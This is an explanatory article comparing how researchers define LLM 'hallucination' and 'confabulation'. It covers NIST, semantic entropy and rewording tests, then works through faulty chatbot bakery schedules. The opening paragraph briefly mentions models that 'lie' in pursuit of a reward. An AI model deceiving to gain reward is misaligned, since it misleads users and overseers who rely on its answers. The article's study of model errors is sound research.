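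Smith and colleagues, whose article came out that November, respond to the same kind of charge. They write that they don't mean to attribute human traits to models and want only a metaphor that is more faithful to the technology. One could also reply to Brender that denying an intention does not ascribe one. A stopped clock, for example, shows the wrong time without intending to deceive anybody. But the phrase rules nothing out unless models can sometimes deceive. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) allow for that in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, where they set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

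Stigma is a weak reason to prefer either "hallucination" or "confabulation". People with dementia, brain injuries and Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder) confabulate, and they have as much reason as anyone to dislike being compared to language models. Neither word applies only to people who are ill, since healthy people also confabulate and some people without a psychiatric disorder hear voices.

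A more serious objection is that "confabulation" suggests memory and belief. A patient who confabulates has lost or muddled a record of his past and sincerely believes the replacement. A language model has no such past. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* treats this as a similarity, because the patient's memory has failed, the model never had one, and both produce ungrounded statements. One could equally call it a difference. Sincerity is even harder to compare, because nobody can tell from the output whether a model is sincere. Most researchers who use the word for models therefore rely on confident wording, which a reader can check, and make no claims about belief.

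Many authors use "hallucination" and "confabulation" as synonyms. The most influential example may be the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists confabulation as one of twelve risks in the 2024 generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations. The profile defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users, and gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it.

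The profile's longer entry also counts as confabulations outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, and outputs that contradict something the model generated earlier in the same context. It isn't clear whether these must also sound confident. The profile also mentions confabulated logic, meaning invented steps presented as justification for an answer. An output can count as a confabulation even if the model wasn't missing any information. In one of NIST's examples, a model has a patient's records but summarizes them wrongly, which leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

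NIST uses "confabulation" for nearly everything that other people call hallucination, including the unfaithful summaries that summarisation researchers have long studied. The new name avoids suggesting perception, but the category is no narrower. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters found "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphic, but does not mention that Brender had made the same complaint about "confabulation" a year earlier.

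Other authors use the word for one kind of hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "confabulation" for an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, so the model may give incompatible answers when asked again. Readers of a risk register that describes a system as confabulating therefore need to know whether the writer follows NIST or a narrower definition.

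Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred the term "fabrication". The word implies neither perception nor memory, and it describes an invented citation well. But in ordinary English, fabricating evidence means inventing it on purpose, and supporters of "confabulation" want to avoid implying intent. "Fabrication" also poorly describes errors in which nothing is invented, such as a plan that lists two real errands in the wrong order.

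The 2023 Undark article preferred "bullshitting", which in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The word usefully covers lucky guesses, because someone who doesn't care about the truth will sometimes tell it. But it is little help to a person with a wrong output, because it describes right and wrong answers from the same model equally. The claim that models are indifferent to truth also needs qualifying, since developers reward correct answers in later training. And indifference is a state of mind, so "bullshitting" attributes a mental state to the model, which is the fault its supporters find in the other terms.

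### Keeping both words

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, keep both words and give each its own job. They are psychiatric researchers, and they compare two kinds of system with two kinds of symptom. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, sometimes outputs words that nobody spoke. They consider this closer to a hallucination, because the system is supposed to convert a sound into text and produces text to which no sound corresponds. ChatGPT sometimes supplies a plausible answer when it lacks the information, and they consider this closer to a confabulation.

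The comparison with hearing voices rests on several similarities. Whisper is more likely to invent words when there is no speech or when someone articulates poorly, and people prone to hearing voices are more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. Each decibel of hearing loss also multiplies the odds of auditory hallucinations by about 1.02, or about 1.8 over thirty decibels. In a study that de Boer and colleagues cite, 38% of Whisper's hallucinations contained explicit harm, and half of those involved physical violence or death. The voices that patients hear are often abusive or threatening too. Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase or switch into a language it was not asked for, and both errors have counterparts in patients.

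For confabulation, de Boer and colleagues list several conditions under which ChatGPT is likely to produce false text:

- It lacks the information, because of limits in its training data or in what it retained from them.
- The prompt is vague or ambiguous, so the model fills in details from typical cases.
- The task needs several steps of reasoning, or the question contains a trick.
- The prompt contains a false assumption, as in "Explain why vaccines cause autism".

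Some writers compare leading prompts with leading questions to witnesses. People who are asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass that wasn't there.

They exclude errors that a model repeats from its training data, saying that such a model is "simply misinformed" and has not confabulated. Farquhar and colleagues make the same exclusion for their own, narrower sense of the word (a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details). The exclusion is reasonable, since a person who learned the wrong date at school and repeats it has not misremembered. But it is hard to apply, because few users can search a model's training data and a misinformed answer reads just like an invented one.

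To explain the resemblance, de Boer and colleagues use predictive processing, the theory that the brain combines its expectations with sensory evidence. A hallucination occurs when expectation outweighs the evidence. Whisper, given a weak signal, similarly relies on the word patterns it learned in training. They also describe an "editor" in human memory that checks whether a recollection fits with other memories and with the current task. Confabulation occurs when this editor fails. A language model on its own has no comparable way to check facts as it writes.

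de Boer and colleagues concede a great deal about the analogy. They place the similarity mainly in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Language models have no episodic memory (memory of events they lived through), no consciousness and no executive control. Whisper does not hear voices, and its violent phrases come from regularities in its training data, where a patient's may be bound up with threat and emotion. Raising a model's temperature is like changing dopamine levels only in that both affect the balance between variety and error. And since models change quickly, they regard every parallel as provisional.

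These concessions answer most of the complaints about anthropomorphism. The distinction between hallucination and confabulation is less secure. When Whisper produces text from silence, one could just as well say that it confabulates by filling in missing information. The difference is that a transcript is supposed to report its input, while an answer from ChatGPT may go beyond the question. By that reasoning, a text model can also hallucinate, because a summary is supposed to report its input too. De Boer and colleagues instead sort errors by type of system and classify those of language models as confabulations.

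For someone with a faulty plan, knowing how the error relates to the input is more useful than knowing what type of system produced it. If a user writes that the pharmacy opens at ten and the model schedules a visit for 9:15, the model had the information and mishandled it. If the user never mentioned opening hours and the model wrote "opens at nine" into the plan, it filled a gap in the input.

### When no information is missing

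When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use this question as an example of confabulation, on the grounds that models may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues use it as the typical example of what they call a semantic illusion, which they contrast with confabulation.

Kim and colleagues do not call the error a confabulation, because a person who answers "two" has the relevant knowledge. That person would get it right if the question were worded differently, or perhaps if they simply heard it again. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that no equivalent rewording, instruction or decoding setting corrects, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is absent or out of reach. The rewording must not give a hint, so asking "Was it really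 Moses?" would not count. If a particular model answered "two" under every permitted condition, they would call that a confabulation. They use the question to illustrate a human error, and a model would have to be tested before its error could be classified.

Here Kim and colleagues are closer to the clinical idea than de Boer and colleagues. If confabulation means filling a gap in memory, it is odd to apply the word to someone whose memory of Noah is intact. De Boer and colleagues open with the gap-filling definition, but it doesn't fit errors on trick questions or in long chains of reasoning, where the model may have every fact it needs.

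The disagreement reverses for the misinformed model. Suppose the training data give the wrong date for a battle, and the model confidently repeats it however one phrases the question. De Boer and colleagues would say the model has not confabulated, but it has under Kim and colleagues' test, because nothing recovers the right date.

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report that physicians traced 64–72% of residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. If so, gap-filling accounts for at most about a third of those errors. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who devised the rewording test.)

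One of their exercises gives an idea of what temporal errors look like. They took twenty case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked models to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the hallucinations. In one case GPT-4o had to build a timeline for a patient with weakness, bruising and loose teeth, and three annotators objected to three different things:

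- The timeline left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis.
- It did not take account of when the patient's two earlier visits to the doctor had happened, although the content was otherwise accurate.
- It put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong points.

The model had the case report in its prompt. Leaving out the operation is, if anything, the opposite of filling a gap. Neither psychiatric term describes the omission well. Putting a finding in the wrong place on a timeline is much like the error in the errand plan, where Ben posts a parcel before Ana has packed it.

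There are several reasons to treat the 64–72% as a rough figure. The annotators in the case-report exercise agreed only modestly on the type of hallucination (0.272 on an index from 0 to 1), and the cause of an error is probably no easier to agree on. The figure also covers only the errors that remained, so if web search or other aids had already removed many errors due to missing facts, reasoning failures would make up a larger share. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* recommends caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

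The share of errors attributed to reasoning also depends on the definition of hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, and *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) points out that this definition includes reasoning errors and biased conclusions. A definition limited to invented facts would have excluded many of these errors from the count, and the share due to reasoning would have been much smaller.

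Gap-filling is still not an adequate general description. If a missing step of reasoning counted as a gap that the model fills with a plausible one, "confabulation" would again cover every wrong answer, since every wrong answer lacks something in that sense. The term is more informative when it is kept for cases where someone can name the missing information, and reasoning errors are described as such.

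Whether a wrong output counts as a confabulation depends on whose definition is in use:

| Criterion | de Boer and colleagues | NIST | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread its input | Closer to hallucination in speech recognition; not applied to text | Yes | Only if no rewording corrects a confident error |
| The model lacked information and filled the gap | Yes | Yes, if the result is false and sounds confident | Only if no rewording corrects a confident error |
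| Intent to deceive | Must be absent | Not part of the definition | Not part of the test |
| Confident wording | Typical | Required for false content, unclear for contradictions | Required |
| Source of the error | Includes faulty reasoning, excludes false training data | Any | Any, if the error persists |

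## Testing an error by repeating and rewording the question

Two papers, both co-written by Yarin Gal, define confabulation by how a model answers when asked again. Farquhar and colleagues repeat the question word for word and measure how much the meaning of the answer varies. Kim and colleagues reword the question and check whether any version gets a correct answer. Some common errors count as confabulation under one definition but not the other.

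### Repeating the question

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a protein variant, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different variant.

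Farquhar and colleagues look for this behaviour in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as part of the context because a short answer such as "Paris" makes no claim by itself. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. "1 October 1998" and "1998" belong in different groups because the full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to check for entailment. The software compares each new answer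 with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The grouping prevents differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. If a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", a measure that compares the exact text counts three different answers, while this method counts one.

The semantic entropy of a question *x* is then

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

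where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of meaning group *c*. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. Otherwise they use the share of the samples that fall in each group. This simpler version performs about as well and needs nothing except the text of the answers. With ten samples and natural logarithms (the unit is then the nat), it gives these results:

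| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six say G12C and four say G12D | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) | 0.67 |
| All ten give the same wrong answer | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| All ten give different answers | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The highest possible value with ten samples is 2.30. In the first row the model is right six times out of ten, but the score would still be 0.67 if it were right four times or never. In the second row the score would still be zero if all ten answers were correct. Semantic entropy therefore covers only the "arbitrary" half of the definition, and someone still has to check whether an answer is wrong.

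Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the score predicts wrong answers. They used five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics) and six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They withheld the source passages that accompany some of these questions, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. The measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

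| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Showing the model several of its answers and asking whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. This is clearly better than the alternatives, but the method still ranks about one in five pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order.

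The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the results as a lower bound on the method's ability to detect confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because the trained classifier could in theory learn to spot other kinds of error and still did worse than their method. The inference is plausible but indirect, since the classifier may have done worse for other reasons. Other researchers have since taken a more direct approach by counting how many errors stay the same when the model answers again.

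Testing longer texts takes an extra step. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false. Regenerating a sentence would not reliably test its claim, because the new sentence might describe the person's family instead of their profession. The researchers had a model write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that did not address the claim's main point.

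### What repetition misses

Sometimes the test fails because the software groups the answers wrongly. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and others were "1998", so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adds that the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. It instead gives each answer degrees of membership, so that an answer can belong partly to two groups.

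Better grouping cannot help if all the answers agree and are wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect* by taking wrong answers from four open models and drawing fifteen more samples for each question. They called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

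The low scores largely result from how the errors were selected. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, so any correct answer that does vary will look less trustworthy. A more useful finding is that, across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If newer models follow the same pattern, repetition will miss a growing share of their errors. A second model can help catch them. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

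Common misconceptions are a likely source of stable errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.58, close to chance. The incorrect answers varied slightly more on average, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Invented citations can also look certain. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), a model can write a plausible reference fluently and with low entropy, while a real reference requires specific details that the model is less sure of. An entropy signal can therefore flag true citations more often than false ones. The paper's remedy is to check whether the cited work exists.

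In a long answer, one false claim can also make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used four small Qwen3 models to compare the first fabrication in a run with the ones that immediately followed it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later fabrications, which outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one. This is probably because the model is continuing text that already contains the first fabrication. If a biography has already named the wrong university, the model may be quite consistent about which department the person joined there.

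*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) questioned how well the usual tests measure detectors. It labelled answers with a language model judge, which agreed with human annotators better than counting overlapping words did. Under the new labels, some detectors lost much of their apparent accuracy, with one score falling by 45.9%. Semantic entropy held up fairly well, averaging 0.760 on one model and 0.712 on another, but simple statistics about answer length did about as well or better. A good score on these question sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector works because it measures meaning.

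### Rewording the question

The test devised by Kim and colleagues requires a question with a known correct answer. They put the question to the model in its original form, *c*<sub>0</sub>, and under a set of other conditions, *V*(*Q*). These conditions combine paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions about how to answer, and different decoding settings. Each response *r*(*c*) is either correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a wrong answer given without one. If the original response is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

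$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ r(c)\ \text{is correct} \\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ r(c)\ \text{is not correct, and}\ \exists c:\ r(c)\ \text{is uncertain} \\
\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ r(c)\ \text{is neither correct nor uncertain}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *c* ranges over the original prompt and all the other conditions. Suppose a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra" under at least one condition, the error is a semantic illusion. If it never answers "Canberra" but says "I don't know" at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty. If it names a wrong city every time, the error is a confabulation, even if the city varies.

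The labels apply to a question and model together, so they don't always fit the particular answer a user received. A user may have received a confident "Sydney", but the error is labelled expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, if the model answered that it didn't know when the question was reworded. Conversely, if a model first answers "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the label is semantic illusion, a type of hallucination, even though neither answer was false. Both results are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' view that hallucinations are confident errors. Anyone labelling a single output should therefore also record how confident it was.

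Kim and colleagues' full set of conditions combined thirty paraphrases, three instructions that asked for a short answer, and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 combinations. Using about ten paraphrases gave similar labels, with agreement with the full set of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The decoding settings also made little difference to the labels, which agreed 85% of the time for the Llama model even though its text was identical only 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

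The researchers also checked whether the paraphrases, which an AI system wrote, gave away the answer. They measured how much each rewording changed the probability of the correct answer, and the average change was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations.

A second labelling scheme added a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. This changed the labels considerably:

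| Label | Short-answer instructions only | With the "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The two schemes differ only in the conditions used for labelling, so the models did not make fewer confident errors on the original questions. Most of the errors changed label because the model expressed uncertainty at least once when the new instruction invited it to. This is encouraging because it suggests that the right instruction can often bring out a warning. It doesn't show how reliably the warning would appear, since expressing uncertainty once is enough to change the label.

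### Why the confabulation rate is an upper bound

A confabulation label means that no condition in the set produced a correct answer, but one more paraphrase might have. A single correct answer changes the label to semantic illusion, so adding conditions can lower the measured confabulation rate but never raise it. Kim and colleagues call this rate an upper bound on the knowledge that the model cannot reach, and they treat the labels as diagnostic results rather than fixed properties of a model.

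When the model can say "I don't know", the bound should also include questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, because they never received a correct answer either. Adding them gives 38% under the first scheme and 36% under the second. The 4% alone would greatly understate how many questions the model never answered correctly.

Lucky guesses make the bound less secure as a measure of what the model doesn't know. Suppose that a model has no idea when someone was born and picks one of 365 dates at random under each of 450 conditions. The chance that it hits the right date at least once is

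$$1 - \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{450} \approx 71\%$$

and one hit makes the error a semantic illusion. With ten conditions the chance is below 3%. Real models don't guess so evenly, but the calculation shows that one correct answer from a very large set is poor evidence of knowledge. The share of correct answers is more informative. Among the semantic illusions in the study, the median share was 17% for one model and 13% for the other.

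Those shares also limit what a user can do with the result, because if a model is right under about one condition in seven, a majority vote over the rewordings will often select a wrong answer. The researcher can recognise the correct answer because they have the answer key.

### Which errors the existing methods correct

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran them on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that the models had to answer without looking anything up. The methods saw only the original question. Seven of them rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, and these are their average results under the first labelling scheme:

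| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the methods missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors they corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The methods detected semantic illusions and confabulations about equally often but corrected far fewer of the confabulations. Under the second scheme, the few remaining confabulations were harder to detect, and the methods missed 50.4% of them. The miss rates had standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points across methods, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap in corrections is much larger than the variation around it.

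This gap may simply follow from the definition of a confabulation as an error that no rewording corrects, since methods that work through prompts should then fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings and that the gap also appears with methods that alter decoding or read the model's internal state. This answers only part of the objection, because all those methods draw on the same model, and a correct answer that the model failed to give under so many conditions was unlikely to appear under another.

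Methods that bring in outside knowledge don't have this limitation. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, a smaller share than of semantic illusions, though the definition doesn't require this difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacks the fact the model needs. They recommend trying a few rewordings before adding a search system. Most of the audited papers that called for outside knowledge had skipped the rewordings.

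Uncertainty signals in the wording of an answer worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations, which by definition contain no uncertain wording. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal state were best at detecting confabulations. People who use a chatbot through a website can't see that state, so this signal is available mainly to developers. The experiments covered two fairly small models and short factual questions, so it isn't clear how far the percentages apply to longer tasks or to stronger systems that search the web.

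### Where the two definitions disagree

The table applies both definitions to five patterns of behaviour. It assumes that the model's original answer was wrong.

| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer on some repeats and a wrong one on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives the same wrong answer to every version of the question | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
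| Gives a different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always gives the same wrong answer to one wording but answers another wording correctly | Not flagged by the test | Semantic illusion |
| Is never right but says "I don't know" to one version | Depends on how much the answers vary | Expressed uncertainty |

The sotorasib answers belong in the first row. Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong ones confabulations because the answers are arbitrary. For Kim and colleagues, the error is a semantic illusion because the occasional correct answer shows that the model can reach the fact. A misconception learned in training belongs in the second row. Farquhar and colleagues don't count it as a confabulation because it has a different cause from an arbitrary answer, while Kim and colleagues do because nothing corrects it.

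Kalai and colleagues' birthday question is an example of the third row. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which have a semantic entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples. Under Kim and colleagues' test, the error would be a confabulation if no rewording led to the right date or an admission of uncertainty. This case also best fits the idea of filling a gap.

Farquhar and colleagues' test, in the fourth row, is narrower than their definition. Wording is arguably an irrelevant detail, like the random seed, so an answer that changes with the wording could count as arbitrary. But the test varies only the seed, and the score is zero if every repeat of one wording produces the same answer. They mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension.

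"Semantic entropy detects confabulations" is a fair summary of Farquhar and colleagues' results, but it would be misleading under Kim and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, many confabulations are stable errors that semantic entropy can't detect, and many of the errors it does detect are semantic illusions instead.

### What the tests reveal about cause

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, and Kim and colleagues say that a confabulation probably involves knowledge that is absent or inaccessible. A spelling question shows why neither connection is certain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although there is only one. Because the answer varied and was always wrong, it is a confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, and also by Kim and colleagues'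 if no rewording produces the right answer. But the model wasn't missing any fact, because the question contained the whole word. It failed at counting the letters, which may be difficult for a model that works on tokens.

High semantic entropy can also occur when nothing is wrong. Ten requests to name a French city might produce ten different correct answers and a score of 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate this variation, which comes from the question, from uncertainty due to limited information. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the related point that high semantic entropy cannot distinguish a gap in knowledge from a failure to pass information through the model or from poor calibration. Low entropy may mean that the model has learned the correct answer, but it may also mean that the model has learned a misconception or is making the same reasoning mistake every time.

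Rewording a question gives stronger evidence that a model has a fact than that it lacks one. If the model answers a good share of the paraphrases correctly, its errors on the rest probably don't come from lacking the fact completely. If it never answers correctly, the fact may be missing from its training data, recorded wrongly there, or present but poorly learned. A paraphrase that nobody tried might also retrieve it. Kim and colleagues accept that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model knows something, and they use "accessible" to mean only that some tested condition produced the right answer.

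Repetition needs no answer key, so a chatbot can use it on a live question and warn the user if its answers disagree. Rewording requires someone to recognise a correct answer, so it is more useful for diagnosing an error later. For a schedule, a validity check can replace the answer key.

### Confabulation as distance from a plausible answer

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, proposes a third definition, which requires only the question and one answer. A program called a sentence encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, so that texts with similar wording and subject matter end up close together. Marín sorts errors by where the answer lands:

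- An unfaithful answer lies closer to the question than to the source text that it should have used.
- A confabulation lies outside the region of answers that would be plausible for the question, for example because it describes an invented institution or mechanism.
- A factual error within the frame lies inside that region but is false, as when someone answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

Under this definition, the model's behaviour is irrelevant. A wrong birthday would presumably be an error within the frame, because it looks just like a correct one, although it is a confabulation under both other definitions.

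Most test sets contain falsehoods that a language model wrote on request, and Marín suspected that such text is unusually easy to detect. He therefore had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, for instance, this person might say that it corrects protein folding, when it cuts DNA. Marín then measured how often an encoder placed the true answer closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across four encoders, the rate was 69–78% for the human confabulations and 88–97% for the ChatGPT-written falsehoods in HaluEval. Falsehoods that Claude wrote for the same 212 questions scored about as low as the human ones, so human authorship alone doesn't explain the difference. All the human answers came from one English speaker, so the exact figures are provisional.

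Marín used the misconceptions in TruthfulQA to test errors within the frame, and his main measure performed at chance level (an AUROC of 0.535). Measuring only how close each answer was to the question did worse than chance, because the false answers tended to be closer.

The test data don't entirely fit the definition, which places confabulations outside the plausible region. Many of the human answers kept the vocabulary and structure of a correct answer and so stayed close to that region. One described the SQL command GROUP BY as splitting a query across several machines, when it combines rows that share a value. In fields where answers follow a template like this, detection was 57%, compared with 88% in fields where answers explain how something works.

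## Labelling a faulty schedule step by step

A schedule can contain several errors at once, and one error can hide another. Checking it in a fixed order makes it easier to name each error before deciding whether to call any of them a hallucination or a confabulation. Suppose that the manager of a small bakery asks a chatbot to schedule three jobs under these rules:

- The oven runs from 9:00 to 15:00 and takes one job at a time.
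- Job A takes two hours, job B two hours and job C one hour.
- C must come after A.
- B must end by 13:00.
- Ana works 9:00–12:00 and Ben works 12:00–15:00. Each job needs one of them for its whole length, with no handover.
- Every job starts on the hour.

The staffing rule means that no job can run across noon, when Ana leaves and Ben arrives. B must therefore start at 9:00 or 10:00, because at 11:00 it would cross noon and any later it would miss its deadline. That leaves only one free hour in the morning, so A has to wait for the afternoon. C must fit in after A and before the oven stops, which puts A at 12:00 and C at 14:00. There are two valid schedules:

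| Job | B starts at 9:00 | B starts at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 9:00–11:00, Ana | 10:00–12:00, Ana |
| A | 12:00–14:00, Ben | 12:00–14:00, Ben |
| C | 14:00–15:00, Ben | 14:00–15:00, Ben |

A short program can confirm this by trying all 150 combinations of start times that fit within the oven's hours.

### The five checks

1. **Format.** Does the output have the required form? Here each job should appear once, with a start, an end and a person.
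2. **Named items.** Does every job, person and machine in the output appear in the request?
3. **Validity.** Does the schedule satisfy each rule, taken one at a time?
4. **Unsupplied facts.** Does the schedule, or the explanation that comes with it, depend on a duration, rule or other fact that the request never gave?
5. **Reruns and rewordings.** Does the error persist when the model answers the same request again, or a reworded version of it?

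The first four checks describe what is wrong with the output, and the fifth describes how the model behaves. Completing the first four is worthwhile even after one finds an error.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, used a similar order to clean the data for a large test of planning by language models. They put the quick, certain checks first. A short program confirmed that each record had its required fields, then that every tool it called was on the list of available tools. A language model then looked for faults in the logic, and people reviewed the results. The program required tool names to match exactly, which suits software but is too strict for people's names. "Anna" in the bakery's schedule is probably a misspelling of "Ana", not a new employee.

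For the validity check, it helps to decide beforehand what each rule means, then write "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" beside it based on the times in the schedule, ignoring any claim in the output that every constraint is met. If the manager had written only that "someone must be present", Ana could hand over to Ben at noon, and A at 9:00, B at 11:00 and C at 13:00 would be a valid schedule.

### Hard rules and preferences

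A schedule is invalid if it breaks a hard constraint, but not if it only fails to meet a preference, so the two need separate lists. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool built around this distinction, in which users write constraints in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. In one example, a manager requires that no worker take two shifts at once and prefers that people have two consecutive days off.

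The tool tests the two kinds differently. For hard constraints it uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events in a formal description of the plan and reports any that break a rule. Such programs often take their rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The bakery's rule that C comes after A could be written as

$$\neg\,\text{start}_C \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; \text{end}_A$$

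which means that C does not start until A has ended. A preference such as "keep a relaxing pace" has no such translation, so a language model judges whether the plan meets it.

A model checker tests a schedule exactly, but only against the rules it is given. U-Define uses a language model to translate the user's words into those formal rules. If the language model turned "B must end by 13:00" into "B must start by 13:00", the checker would approve schedules that miss the deadline. Someone should read the translated rules before trusting the result.

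Earlier tools let users give each constraint a numerical weight, but users did not know which numbers to choose. U-Define offers only two categories, hard and soft. In its user studies, participants found the tool more useful and were more satisfied when they could make this distinction, and the added choice did not make the tool less usable.

Suppose the bakery's manager would like the oven to be free from 9:00 to 10:00 for cleaning. Starting B at 9:00 doesn't meet this preference, but the schedule is still valid, so "unmet preference" is an adequate label. If the model also wrote that it had kept the first hour free, that sentence would be false and would need a separate label.

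### Four faulty outputs

Here are four answers the chatbot might give. Before the last one, the manager adds a job D without saying how long it takes.

| Output | Schedule or answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 9:00–11:00, Ana; B 11:00–13:00, Carla; C 13:00–14:00, Ben |
| 2 | A 9:00–11:00, Ana; B 11:00–13:00, Ben; C 13:00–14:00, Ben |
| 3 | "No schedule exists, because the oven must cool for an hour between jobs." |
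| 4 | B 9:00–11:00, Ana; D 11:00–12:00, Ana; A 12:00–14:00, Ben; C 14:00–15:00, Ben |

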